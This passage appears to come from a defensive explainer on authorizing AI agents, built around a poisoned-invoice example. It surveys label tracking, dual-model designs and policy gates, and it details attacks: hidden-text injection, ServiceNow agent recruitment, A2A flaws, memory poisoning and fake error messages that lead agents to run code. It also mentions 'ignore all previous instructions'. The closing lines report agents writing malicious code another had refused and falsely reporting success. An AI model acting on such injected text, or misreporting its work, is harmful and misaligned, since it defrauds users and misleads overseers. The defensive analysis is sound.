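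Meta says the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it, and lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule does not solve. The rule also fits some work badly, such as background processes in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective, for example an overnight payment run. Meta is researching whether other AI systems could give the approval, but the outcome would then depend on a model's judgement again.

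### Least agency

Both rules concern what an agent can reach and who can influence it. OWASP's "least agency" also limits how much the agent may do on its own. OWASP introduced the principle with a list of the ten main risks for agent applications, which *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced in December. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the principle as granting agents only the autonomy they need for "safe, bounded tasks".

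The difference from least privilege is easiest to see in two finance agents with identical permissions. One pays all twelve of this week's invoices as soon as Dana makes her request. The other pays invoices under $500 if the supplier's account hasn't changed, and stops to ask Dana about the rest. A review of their permissions would find no difference, but the second agent has far less opportunity to do harm. A company can limit an agent's autonomy in several ways:

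- It can set a maximum number of steps or payments before the agent must stop.
- It can decide whether the agent may start work without a request.
- It can name the actions that always need a person's approval.
- It can impose a delay between two actions, such as a day between changing a bank account and paying into it.

The delay targets the harmful sequence directly, so nobody has to work out which edits are malicious. It gives the company time to phone the supplier, but this only helps if someone calls. OWASP's page on excessive agency similarly notes that rate limits on actions don't prevent harm but give people more time to notice it.

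These controls resemble the limits that companies already place on their bookkeepers, but with agents, such limits now make sense for software too. An ordinary payment program has no autonomy to restrict, because its programmers have already decided what it will do in each case. Auth0, a company that sells login systems, describes autonomy as a new variable that agents have introduced alongside privilege.

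However, least agency is harder to apply than least privilege. An administrator can list an agent's permissions and remove one, but autonomy has no standard unit, and limiting an agent to "safe, bounded tasks" requires already knowing which tasks are safe. The Replit deletion showed that the limits also have to be in ordinary code, not in the prompt. OWASP recommends that the systems receiving an agent's requests, not a model, decide whether to authorize them.

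The number of approvals matters too. If each of the twelve invoices takes five tool calls and Dana has to approve every call, she gets 60 requests in one payment run and is more likely to approve them without reading, which NIST warns about. If she approves only changes of bank account, she gets about one request a month and has time to phone the supplier.

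## Can authorization follow the task and the data?

The finance agent's role lets it change a supplier's bank account number whether the new number came from the company's files or from a stranger's PDF. Authorization could be more precise if software tracked where each value came from, or if the agent got new permissions for each task. Researchers have built agents both ways, and both designs still leave some decisions to a person.

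### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label along as programs copy and combine the data. ADEPT did this with classification levels. The general theory dates from 1976, when Dorothy Denning described how to arrange labels in an order that software can check. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) draws on her work to define such a system for agents. It has four parts:

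- a set of labels
- an order that determines which flows between labels the system permits
- a function that gives each piece of data its label
- a check that compares the label of the data with the label of its destination before the data moves

A label can record who may read the data (secrecy) or who may have influenced it (integrity). *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the two combine differently when data from several sources is merged. If Dana and her manager may read a contract, and Dana and an auditor may read a price list, only Dana may read a summary of both. But if a supplier wrote an invoice and Dana wrote a note, either of them may have influenced a text derived from both.

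The simplest integrity labels are T for trusted and U for untrusted. If a program computes z from x and y, then:

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The symbol ⊔ means "join", and here the result is U if either input is U. Dana's company could now write the rule that a payment's account number must not derive from an untrusted source:

permit pay(account, amount) only if label(account) = T

With the poisoned invoice, the rule works as follows:

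1. The mail tool labels every attachment U, because anyone can send one. The supplier database labels its account numbers T.
2. The script extracts the invoice's text, including the white sentence. All of this text has the label U.
3. The reader agent writes its summary from the invoice, so the summary is U as well.
4. The finance agent asks to change the supplier's account. The rule covers only payments, so the edit goes through, and the database stores the new number with its label U.
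5. The finance agent orders the payment. The account number is U, and the software refuses.

The amount is also U, but the rule doesn't restrict it because Dana wants the invoice to determine the amount. Nobody has to recognise the attack, and the attacker can't get past the check by rewording the hidden text.

A real company would probably go wrong at step 4. An ordinary supplier database has a column for the account number but none for its label. If the database drops the label, the number comes back as T the next time an agent looks it up. The company must store labels with its records or apply the same rule to edits. In Costa and colleagues' formal model, whatever a tool writes gets the combined label of everything that went into the call.

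The rule also does not govern whether the company should pay at all, so hidden text could lead the agent to pay a genuine supplier twice. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy that covers this case by requiring the label T for the decision to call the tool, as well as for any argument the company wants to protect.

### Separating the planner from the reader

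That requirement is hard to meet when a language model makes the decision. In a conventional program, software can follow a value from line to line. Nobody can do this reliably inside a model, so the cautious approach is to give everything the model writes the combined label of everything in its context. Once the finance agent's model has read the reader agent's summary, its decision to pay is labeled U, and so is an account number that it copied correctly from the supplier database. When Costa and colleagues tested an ordinary GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo's simulated banking tasks, it completed 98.8% of the tasks without label checks and 37.5% with them.

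Willison suggested a remedy in 2023, which he called the dual LLM pattern. As *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes it, a privileged model has the tools but never sees untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads untrusted data and has no tools. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed the idea into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Dana's request would go through it like this:

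1. The privileged model reads Dana's request and writes a plan as a small program. The plan is to find this week's invoices, extract the supplier and amount from each, look up the supplier's account and pay.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it fetches an invoice, it stores the text in a variable that the privileged model can refer to but not read.
3. The interpreter passes the invoice to the quarantined model, which returns the supplier's name and the amount. These go into variables too.
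4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the policies against the origin of every argument.
5. The interpreter looks up the account on file and pays.

The quarantined model may well follow the instructions in the white text, but it has no tool for changing a supplier's account, and the plan contains no such step. It can at most return a false name or amount.

This protection can also block legitimate tasks. Kolluri and colleagues point out that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return. If a supplier really has changed banks, Dana's plan has no step for that either. They put the loss from systems of this kind at up to 30% of task completion on AgentDojo. They also consider the usual comparison unfair, because researchers required the protected agents to finish without human help but scored the unprotected ones as if a person had approved every risky action.

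Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a more flexible system called FIDES. It hides a tool's result from the planning model only if the result would lower the trust level of the model's context. The planning model can also choose to read a hidden value, but the policies then block its consequential actions.

A middle course for cases like a change of bank is for the planning model to have the quarantined model answer a question about the invoice, with software that accepts only "yes" or "no". Dana's planner could use this to check whether the invoice mentions new bank details and, if so, refer the matter to Dana. An attacker might still cause a wrong answer, but one bit is too small to hold an instruction or an account number. Costa and colleagues didn't include these restricted answers in their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them.

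In those tests, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. With policy checks on, none succeeded against FIDES. Costa and colleagues had inspected three apparent successes by hand and rejected them. Without the checks, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES, so hiding the data doesn't stop every injection by itself. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed without attacks.

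| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

A better model recovers some of the loss. With o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, mainly because o1 handled the variables more skilfully. Both o1 and GPT-4o are old, so a current model would probably do better still. But most of GPT-4o's failures were the policy working as intended. Many of the banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy exists to prevent.

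The security result also depends on labels that would be hard for a company to reproduce. Costa and colleagues labeled a data field untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. Dana's company has no such list of attacks and would have to decide for itself which fields strangers can influence.

*Language-Based Agent Control* proposes a less restrictive system, which lets the model that reads untrusted data keep its tools and restricts its calls only after it has read such data. The reader agent could then search the mailbox freely until it opened the first invoice.

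### Permissions for a single task

Systems that track labels have to control what enters the model's context, which usually means rebuilding the agent. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, leave the agent as it is and put a check between it and its tools. Their system keeps a list of rules about tool names and arguments and refuses any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules for each task and revises them as the agent learns more. For Dana's request, this could happen:

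1. The model reads Dana's request and permits the agents to search the mailbox, open attachments, look up suppliers and create payments.
2. After the agent looks up a supplier, the model proposes to allow payments only to the account on file. This narrows the permissions, so Progent applies the change immediately.
3. After the agent reads the poisoned invoice, the model proposes to permit edits to supplier records. This expands the permissions, so Progent holds the change until someone approves it.

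A language model that has read the invoice can't be trusted to tell a narrowing from an expansion, so Progent leaves this to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An update that removes ten permissions and adds one therefore still needs approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates did.

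Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o and an approver that accepted every expansion, to represent a careless user. Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a second set of tests with ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without Progent. Each policy revision takes extra calls to a language model, but Shi and colleagues don't report the delay. Most of the attacks that still worked on ASB used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

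Most of the benefit came from the first policy, which the model writes before it receives any untrusted text. With that policy alone, the rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%. This suggests that many injected instructions are unrelated to the user's task, such as an instruction to make a payment during a search for a restaurant. Dana's case is harder because a change of bank account is closely related to paying an invoice.

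*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and because malicious tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. The solver resolves the second problem only if the approver refuses the wrong expansions. In step 3, Dana would get the same request whether the invoice contained a genuine notice or an attacker's text, because Progent compares permissions and doesn't track where the account number came from.

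*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies attribute-based access control, an early form of which Saltzer and Schroeder knew as access limited to office hours. A central server allows each proposed tool call, denies it or sends it to a person for review. Its rules can refer to the agent's identity and role, the tool, the arguments, the destination address and the history of the session. A rule based on history could stop the dangerous sequence in Dana's case by denying any payment to a supplier whose account the agent has changed in the same session. An attacker could get around this rule by having the agent change the account in one session and make the payment in another the following week.

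Developers can add AgentGuard to an agent with about ten lines of code, and it has adapters for LangChain and AutoGen. Luo and colleagues report no tests of its security, its effect on task completion or the delay it adds, so its value is unproven. AgentGuard also makes its decisions on a server but relies on code on the agent's side to enforce them, so an attacker who can run code there might bypass it. Podala Narasimha therefore repeats important rules in the system that receives the request, so that they hold even if someone calls that system directly with a stolen token. For Dana's company, that system would be the supplier database or the payment service.

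### Separation of duties inside the agent

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) divides the handling of an action among four components. A planner proposes the action, a gate decides whether to allow it, an executor runs it, and an auditor reviews the records later. The gate and its rules are ordinary software, kept where the agent cannot change them. The planner can submit an action as a form with a named operation and typed arguments, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a free-form command.

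An approval applies only to the exact bytes that the gate examined, and it works once. Jing added both conditions after tests showed they were necessary. In an early version, the gate checked only the description of an action, so an agent could get approval for a harmless file and replace it with another before the executor ran it. When the executor also checked the file, the system blocked 90.3% of such attacks, up from 61.3%.

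Jing tested eight versions of the system on 313 cases. They include ordinary tasks, openly dangerous commands, disguised commands and attempts to misuse an approval. The disguised commands succeeded at these rates:

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No protection | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% |
| Full architecture in an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

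The last improvement comes entirely from the sandbox, a classical control that needs no information about the agent's task. The 7.7% figure comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks in a real sandbox, 7.6% had an effect, but they weren't the ones the model had predicted, so the agreement between the two figures is largely a coincidence.

The protected system refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%). The gate allowed all six, but the sandbox blocked them because the two had different lists of permitted folders. The delay depended on the size of the log. With 50,000 entries, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds, and a better search method reduced this to under one millisecond. A delay of that size wouldn't matter in a payment run.

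This preprint is by one researcher, whose tests used one Windows computer. The attacks are mostly disguised system commands, so they provide little evidence about business fraud. A request to change a supplier's account would reach the gate as a properly completed form with nothing disguised, and the gate would allow it unless a rule blocked it or a person rejected it.

### Human approval as authorization

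Each of these systems eventually sends the difficult cases to a person. The approval is then an authorization in its own right, and its quality depends on what the person sees. Dana might get any of these requests about the same invoice:

- "Allow the finance agent to edit supplier records for this task?"
- "Change the supplier's account to the following number?"
- "Treat this invoice as trusted?"
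- "An emailed invoice asks to replace the supplier's account on file. Phone the supplier before you approve."

Only the last request shows Dana where the new number came from and how she could verify it. A system can write that request only if it has kept the number's provenance. It can write the other three from a list of tools and arguments.

An agent also shouldn't ask a person for approval too often. NIST's warning about people who click "allow" without reading applies to any agent that asks before every action. Kolluri and colleagues measure this burden by counting the actions that need approval in the tasks an agent completes, and the tasks it completes with at most k approvals each. Basic label checks reduced the number of requests on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5, because the agent had to ask only when software couldn't show that an action complied with the policy. Their own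 agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when it plans. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks without any.

Prudentia sometimes makes fewer approval requests by asking the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once and let the agent do all ten. This would be dangerous for Dana, because she would see nothing wrong with the invoice and endorse it, and the white text would become trusted along with the rest. Endorsement is safer when it covers only a value the user can see and check, such as the amount.

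Ordinary software, rather than the model, should decide when a person has to be asked. Jing instructed three models from different developers to seek approval before any dangerous action and gave each of them 150 cases five times. By Jing's count, the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations, but that figure overstates the danger because it includes requests for approval, which Jing assumed an agent might grant itself. The models' inconsistency is stronger evidence against leaving the decision to them. All five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model, although Jing had used the setting that should make answers most repeatable.

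The evidence about the people who approve requests is weaker. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user approves every action in a completed task, so they measure the number of requests, not the quality of the answers. Shi and colleagues find that 1.0% of attacks on AgentDojo succeed when the approver accepts everything, and none succeed when a careful reviewer rejects unsafe permissions. An employee with sixty requests and a deadline probably falls between these extremes, but a benchmark of general attacks can't show how she would respond to a plausible request from a familiar supplier. Jing identifies human persuadability as an attack surface but does not measure it.

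The company can limit the harm from a mistaken approval. Podala Narasimha recommends that agents submit changes in a form that people can review and reverse. An edit to a supplier record can wait as a proposal until a second clerk has checked it. A bank transfer may be impossible to recover, so it makes sense for Dana to focus on the edit. If nobody answers a request for approval, it should expire as a refusal, as in Jing's design.

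### Policies, open-ended tasks and false content

Someone has to write the rules and assign the labels. For invoices this is manageable, because accountants have long known which details a fraudster would want to change. For a general office assistant, the company would have to make similar decisions about every tool and kind of data. If a language model writes the policies, as in Progent, the company saves labour but has to rely on the model to interpret the task correctly.

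Costa and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. The currency converter described earlier breaks this assumption, because its description asks for the supplier's bank details. That text would reach the planning model with the label T. Since the label checks treat descriptions as trusted, the company has to review them before it connects the tool.

The checks also work best when the request determines the steps. In AgentDojo's banking tests, 43.8% of tasks depend on data that the agent finds while working. Suppose Dana asks the orchestrator to deal with whatever the suppliers have written this week. The emails legitimately determine what the agents do, so a strict policy would block most of the work. A company could let the emails trigger only actions on a fixed list, such as paying an invoice, answering a question or forwarding a complaint, and send anything else to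 Dana. This keeps most of the protection, but the task is no longer open-ended.

A perfect record of where data came from doesn't guarantee that the data is true. Costa and colleagues note that an email could still cause the quarantined model to return an empty summary. Shi and colleagues excluded from their tests two attacks that used false information to make an agent choose one legitimate hotel over another, because even a person couldn't have detected the manipulation. A supplier who bills $12,000 for work worth $1,200 can send an invoice with no hidden text, and the rule about account numbers will permit the payment. To catch the overcharge, the company needs an older control, such as comparing the invoice with the purchase order.

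The label T can also be misleading, because it records that a value came from a source the company trusts, and that source may be wrong. If a caller posing as the supplier persuades a clerk to enter a new account number in the database, the number gets the label T, and the finance agent's payment to the caller passes every check.

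## What changes when agents delegate to each other and share memory?

Dana's company gave the mailbox to one agent and the payment service to another, so the agent that reads strangers' emails can't spend money. Engineers call this privilege separation. Like segmentation, it limits what an attacker gains by taking over one part of a system, and it assumes that a part with few permissions can't command a part with many.

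In ordinary software, programmers make this assumption true by limiting what one part can request from another. For example, a public website may send a product number to an internal stock system, which returns the number of units left. An attacker who takes over the website can look up the stock of every product, but no product number will make the stock system delete its records.

The reader agent, by contrast, gives the finance agent a one-paragraph summary in English. The finance agent's model may treat any sentence in it as a fact, a request or an order. Even if the company blocked all other traffic between the two agents, the hidden text from the invoice would still get through in the summary, which the company permits.

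*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes the assumptions built into different frameworks. AutoGen's agents converse, so its design assumes that each agent interprets the others' language correctly. CrewAI, in which a manager agent assigns tasks to workers, assumes that a task description accurately represents the task's scope. An attacker who can influence the wording can break either assumption without changing any code.

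The frameworks don't compensate with controls of their own. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) found no built-in authorization or limits on delegation in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen, after running LangGraph and inspecting the code of the other two. MCP's use of OAuth addresses part of the problem, but it doesn't narrow permissions at each handover between agents.

Models may not object to a bad request from another agent either. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested ran a malicious command when a peer agent passed it on without any justification.

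The company can restore a narrow connection by replacing the summary with a form. The reader agent would fill in a supplier number, an invoice number, an amount and a due date, and ordinary software would reject anything else. Adding a free-text "comments" field would bring back the original problem. Even without one, the amount could still be false, and a genuine change of bank would have to reach Dana some other way.

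### ServiceNow's Now Assist

ServiceNow sells software for handling support tickets and other internal requests, and Now Assist is its AI platform. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the company AppOmni, showed how one agent there could recruit another. AppOmni published his account of the test, which went as follows:

1. Costello created a user who could open tickets but couldn't read other people's.
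2. This user opened a ticket with a hostile description. It told any agent reading it to copy the text of a confidential ticket into this one, and to look for other agents if it couldn't do so itself.
3. An administrator asked an agent that categorises tickets to process the new one.
4. The platform found a second agent that could read and update records.
5. The confidential text was soon in the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read it.

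The access rules worked, since the low-privilege user never opened the confidential ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. But by default, these agents run with the permissions of the person who starts the interaction, even if someone else wrote the text they read. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outsider.

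Three defaults made this possible. The available models supported agent discovery, agents published to the same channel automatically formed a team, and teammates could discover one another. An administrator could therefore connect the two agents without deciding that one should be able to call on the other.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. He agreed that it wasn't a bug, telling The Hacker News (2025) that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". Customers therefore have to change the settings themselves rather than wait for a patch.

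Costello recommends dividing agents into teams that each contain only the agents one task needs, and requiring a person to supervise tools that change records or send email. AppOmni also recommends its own monitoring product, but the other measures work without it. Dividing agents this way is a form of segmentation, and it helps because ordinary software controls which agents can find each other. It helps less when one task needs both an agent that reads outside text and an agent with powerful tools, as Dana's task does.

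### Signatures and the right to ask

The finance agent needs a signature or some other proof of origin to be sure that a summary came from the reader agent. But the poisoned summary does come from the reader agent, so a signature on it would be valid.

The company needs a separate rule for whether the reader agent may request a change of bank account. The rule might let the reader agent report invoice details but let only Dana request changes to supplier accounts. Software can enforce this easily if requests arrive as forms, but in a free-text summary it would first have to recognise which sentences are requests.

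The same gap exists between companies. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol through which agents from different organisations find each other and delegate tasks. Google introduced it in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation took over its governance that June. MCP connects an agent to tools, whereas A2A connects it to other agents, whose reasoning and tools it can't see. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABreak*, divide an exchange into six stages. If Dana's orchestrator used an outside agent to check suppliers' tax numbers, they would look like this:

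1. The orchestrator fetches the outside agent's card, a file that lists its name, skills, address and login method.
2. It logs in by that method.
3. It sends a message, and the outside agent either answers at once or opens a task.
4. The outside agent works on the task and sends updates.
5. It may pause to ask for more information or new credentials.
6. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.

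Lotfi and colleagues turned the written specification into a model with 37 states and 76 transitions. They then searched it for attacks by participants who obey every rule, with every optional safeguard switched on. They report eleven flaws, including these:

- The protocol has no way to verify skills. A signed card proves who published it, but not that the agent can check tax numbers. A dishonest agent could collect the supplier data and return invented results.
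- Each agent knows only its immediate caller. If the outside agent passes the task to another agent that demands credentials, the demand travels back to Dana and appears to come from her own orchestrator. Token chains could preserve the origin, but A2A doesn't require them.
- Conversations have no owner. Any logged-in client that knows a conversation's ID can add a task to it, receive an answer based on someone else's history, and leave text that affects later answers.

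These gaps are in the A2A specification, and a company that runs an A2A server can close some of them itself, for example by checking who started each conversation. The analysis relied heavily on language models, and experts confirmed 11 of the 15 distinct flaws in the models' output. The A2A steering committee is working with Lotfi and colleagues on changes to the specification.

### What agent cards contain

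An agent card can influence an orchestrator before the two agents exchange any messages. The card's name, description and list of skills are free text, and the orchestrator's model reads them to decide which agent to use. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains to see what real cards contain. It found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains, so public use of A2A was still rare.

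Two reviewers judged 282 of the cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency analysis agent called Einstein. Amid ordinary marketing text, it stated that "Einstein should be the top recommendation" for certain requests. A human reader would probably take this for advertising, but a model may follow it as an instruction. The reviewers judged only the cards' text, so some of the 282 benign cards may belong to agents that behave badly.

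Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also tested whether language models could screen cards. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards but flagged 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged almost half of the benign cards. Nine models detected between 25.8% and 92.3% of a set of artificial attacks. A short list of vetted outside agents would be more dependable for Dana's company, but the orchestrator could no longer discover new ones by itself.

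### Memory that outlasts the attack

Shared memory also passes text between agents, but the text may arrive weeks later. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a set of tests for memory poisoning, describes the process with two formulas:

M(t) = U(M(t−1), τ(t))

c(t) = ρ(M(t−1), x(t))

M(t) is the memory after session t, τ(t) is everything that happened in that session, and U is the operation that updates the memory. When a new task x(t) begins, the retrieval operation ρ selects stored text c(t) for the model to read. If an attacker plants text in one session and the update keeps any of it, every later session can retrieve what was kept without further action by the attacker.

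If the reader agent saves the false account number to the shared memory, the finance agent may use it weeks later, even if Dana has deleted the poisoned invoice. The supplier's next invoice contains no hidden text, so a filter on incoming mail will not flag it.

The usual integrity controls don't help either, because they protect stored data from tampering, and the account number was already false when the reader agent saved it. An access rule that lets only the two agents write to the memory would allow the entry, since the reader agent is one of them. A checksum, a short value computed from the stored data, shows whether an entry has changed since it was written, and this one hasn't. A backup would also preserve the false number.

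A clerk who enters a false number in an ordinary database usually knows that she is changing a record, whereas many agents save notes as a routine part of their work. Agent memory can also hold instructions, and an entry such as "this supplier's changes need no phone call" would weaken a safeguard in every later payment run. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that agents retrieve long-term entries without verifying their origin.

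*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) separates three steps that must all succeed. The agent has to save the attacker's information, retrieve it for a later task, and act on it. The overall chance is therefore:

P(attack) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(used, if retrieved)

A high success rate for one step can make an attack look stronger than it is. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites an attack that planted entries in memory 98.2% of the time using only ordinary queries, but planting entries is only the first step. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, attacks on two agent systems succeeded 50.46% of the time on average. They succeeded more often against agents that read and wrote memory more aggressively, so a company can reduce the risk by limiting how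 much its agents use memory.

Warnings in the prompt are less dependable. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save invented facts about a user. Prompt-based defences worked inconsistently across models and against attackers who adapted to them.

Shared memory also lets a weak agent pass text to a powerful one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* calculates how such text might spread in an invented system with two kinds of agent. Within either kind alone, the spread would die out, because an affected agent passes the text to fewer than one other on average. But the text also passes between the two kinds, which raises the overall growth factor to 1.092, just enough for the spread to continue. Limits on outside contact and persistent memory reduce the factor to 0.381. The paper's review of evidence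 up to August 2026 found no public case of its worst scenario, in which a dormant entry later triggers destruction across many agents.

Research on these slow attacks is limited. Chu surveyed papers up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* and *MemoryDojo* have since begun to fill that gap.

### Twelve experiments on four frameworks

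Lazer and colleagues, whose comparison of LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw appeared earlier, also attacked all four. Each framework ran gpt-4o-mini, with the same goals and tools as far as its design allowed. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it had a real unauthorized effect, such as opening a protected file, and not if the model merely proposed a bad command.

| Experiment | What the attacker tried | Result |
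|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct injection | Have the agent open a secret file, through the user's request | One of four wordings worked on every framework except AutoGen; no answer revealed the secret |
| 2. Indirect injection | The same, through a document | The same |
| 3. Tool chaining | Combine permitted tools to read, encode and copy a secret | All four read the secret |
| 4. Shell commands | List and delete a folder's contents | No damage in any framework |
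| 5. Encoded instructions | Pass a coded order through a weak component to a powerful one | Worked in three, partly in LangChain |
| 6. Stale file check | Redirect a file link after the software has checked it | All four vulnerable |
| 7. Path traversal | Name a file outside the permitted folder | All four blocked it |
| 8. Delegated command | Have a planner order a connection that gives an outsider control | A filter blocked it in all four |
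| 9. Session memory | Plant false claims in the conversation | 66.9% to 92.8% success |
| 10. Stored memory | Plant false claims in long-term memory | 45.1% to 49.3% success |
| 11. Delegation | Have one agent order another to read a secret file | Worked in all four without a check, in none with one |
| 12. Forged approval | Claim that a reviewer has approved an action | Worked in all four without a check, in none with one |

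The messages that worked in the first two experiments described the secret file as something the agent had to inspect to write a complete summary. Cruder messages, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, failed everywhere. In the third experiment, the agents were only supposed to summarise a report, but they also had tools for reading, encoding and writing files, and no software limited those tools to the task.

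The two experiments with file paths involve old problems. In the sixth, the software checked a link that led to a harmless report, and the attacker then redirected the link to a private file before the agent read it. In the AutoGen version, one agent approved the path and another relied on that approval. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against reusing old checks in this way. The seventh experiment used a path that led outside the permitted folder. Path checks in three of the frameworks and a sandbox in OpenClaw blocked it.

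The fifth experiment tests privilege separation most directly. A decoder with no access to files received a message in Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary letters and digits. Its output went automatically to an executor that could create files, and the executor did what the decoded text asked. Denying the decoder file access therefore did not prevent the attack. LangChain's executor also created a file, though with a garbled name, so its partial result was not a defence.

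The system in the eighth experiment had the same weakness, but a filter stopped the dangerous command at the last moment. Such a filter works because a connection that gives an outsider control is recognisable. A fraudulent change of bank account would be harder to catch because it looks like any other change. In the fourth experiment, LangChain's agent accepted the attacker's instructions, and only an approval step prevented the damage.

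In the eleventh experiment, a project summary contained an order to read a protected file, along with a claim of administrative authority. In the unprotected version, an agent with access to the file obeyed and put the secret in its report. In the protected version, software checked whether the agent passing on the order had the right to delegate it, then removed the order and withheld the file-reading tool. In the twelfth experiment, a reviewer issued a structured record naming the approved action and file, and a coordinator checked the record before anything ran, so a claim of approval was no longer enough.

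The unprotected versions were deliberately built without checks, so their failure is unsurprising, but it shows that none of the frameworks added a check by default.

The memory experiments measured how often an agent repeated a false claim. "Clean accuracy" in this table is the share of ordinary questions the agent answered correctly.

| | Session attack success | Session clean accuracy | Stored-memory attack success | Stored-memory clean accuracy |
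|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 78.0% | 87.5% | 47.6% | 28.7% |
| LangGraph | 92.6% | 90.7% | 49.3% | 33.3% |
| AutoGen | 92.8% | 90.3% | 48.3% | 31.5% |
| OpenClaw | 66.9% | 61.3% | 45.1% | 24.1% |

Within a session, the false claims appeared as recaps, handover notes or emergency messages. Three of the frameworks had a second step or agent to verify or criticise the draft answer, but the attacks succeeded most often against two of these, LangGraph and AutoGen. A second step or agent can't catch a false claim if the only evidence it has is the same conversation. OpenClaw resisted the attacks best but also answered the fewest ordinary questions correctly, so it may simply have used the conversation less.

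The results for stored memory are harder to interpret. All four frameworks shared one retrieval system, which returned poisoned entries for 82.3% of the relevant questions. The observed success rates imply that roughly 55% to 60% of those retrievals misled the agent. But 72 of the 156 stored records were false, a much higher share than most attackers could plant. The agents also answered at most a third of the clean questions correctly by the study's scoring, so the memory system performed poorly even without an attacker.

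The whole study also used a small model from 2024, and newer models resist injection better. Lazer and colleagues wrote many of the protections in code for the application, so the results describe those configurations, not the frameworks as sold. They didn't thoroughly test credentials, enterprise identity systems or external policy servers. A payment service that required a token valid for only one task might have stopped some of the attacks.

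### Do other tests agree?

An earlier study, *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025), shows how a handoff can defeat an agent's own caution. The study tested attacks on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, another framework for teams of agents. In the simplest version, a user asks the system to open a file that contains a fake error message saying that the only way to read the file is to run it as a program. The file agent passes this message on, and the orchestrator treats it as a status report from a trusted agent. The orchestrator then tells the code agent to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the machine.

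With malicious web pages, the attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs, averaged over models. For AutoGen, a simple average of the published per-model results is 67% to 77%, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. GPT-4o never ran such code when the user directly asked it to, but it did in 58% to 90% of runs in the web attack, depending on the orchestrator.

Triedman and colleagues consider this a new attack, distinct from indirect prompt injection, partly because standard injection texts almost never worked in their tests. But it still meets Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's definition of indirect injection, because the instruction arrives in outside content. The standard texts may have been less convincing than an error message. The comparison with Hardy's compiler is stronger, because the file agent presents an outsider's request as its own report and the orchestrator uses its own authority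 to act on it.

A refusal by one agent didn't always protect the others. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file agent wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and the execution agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the attack but reported success to the orchestrator.

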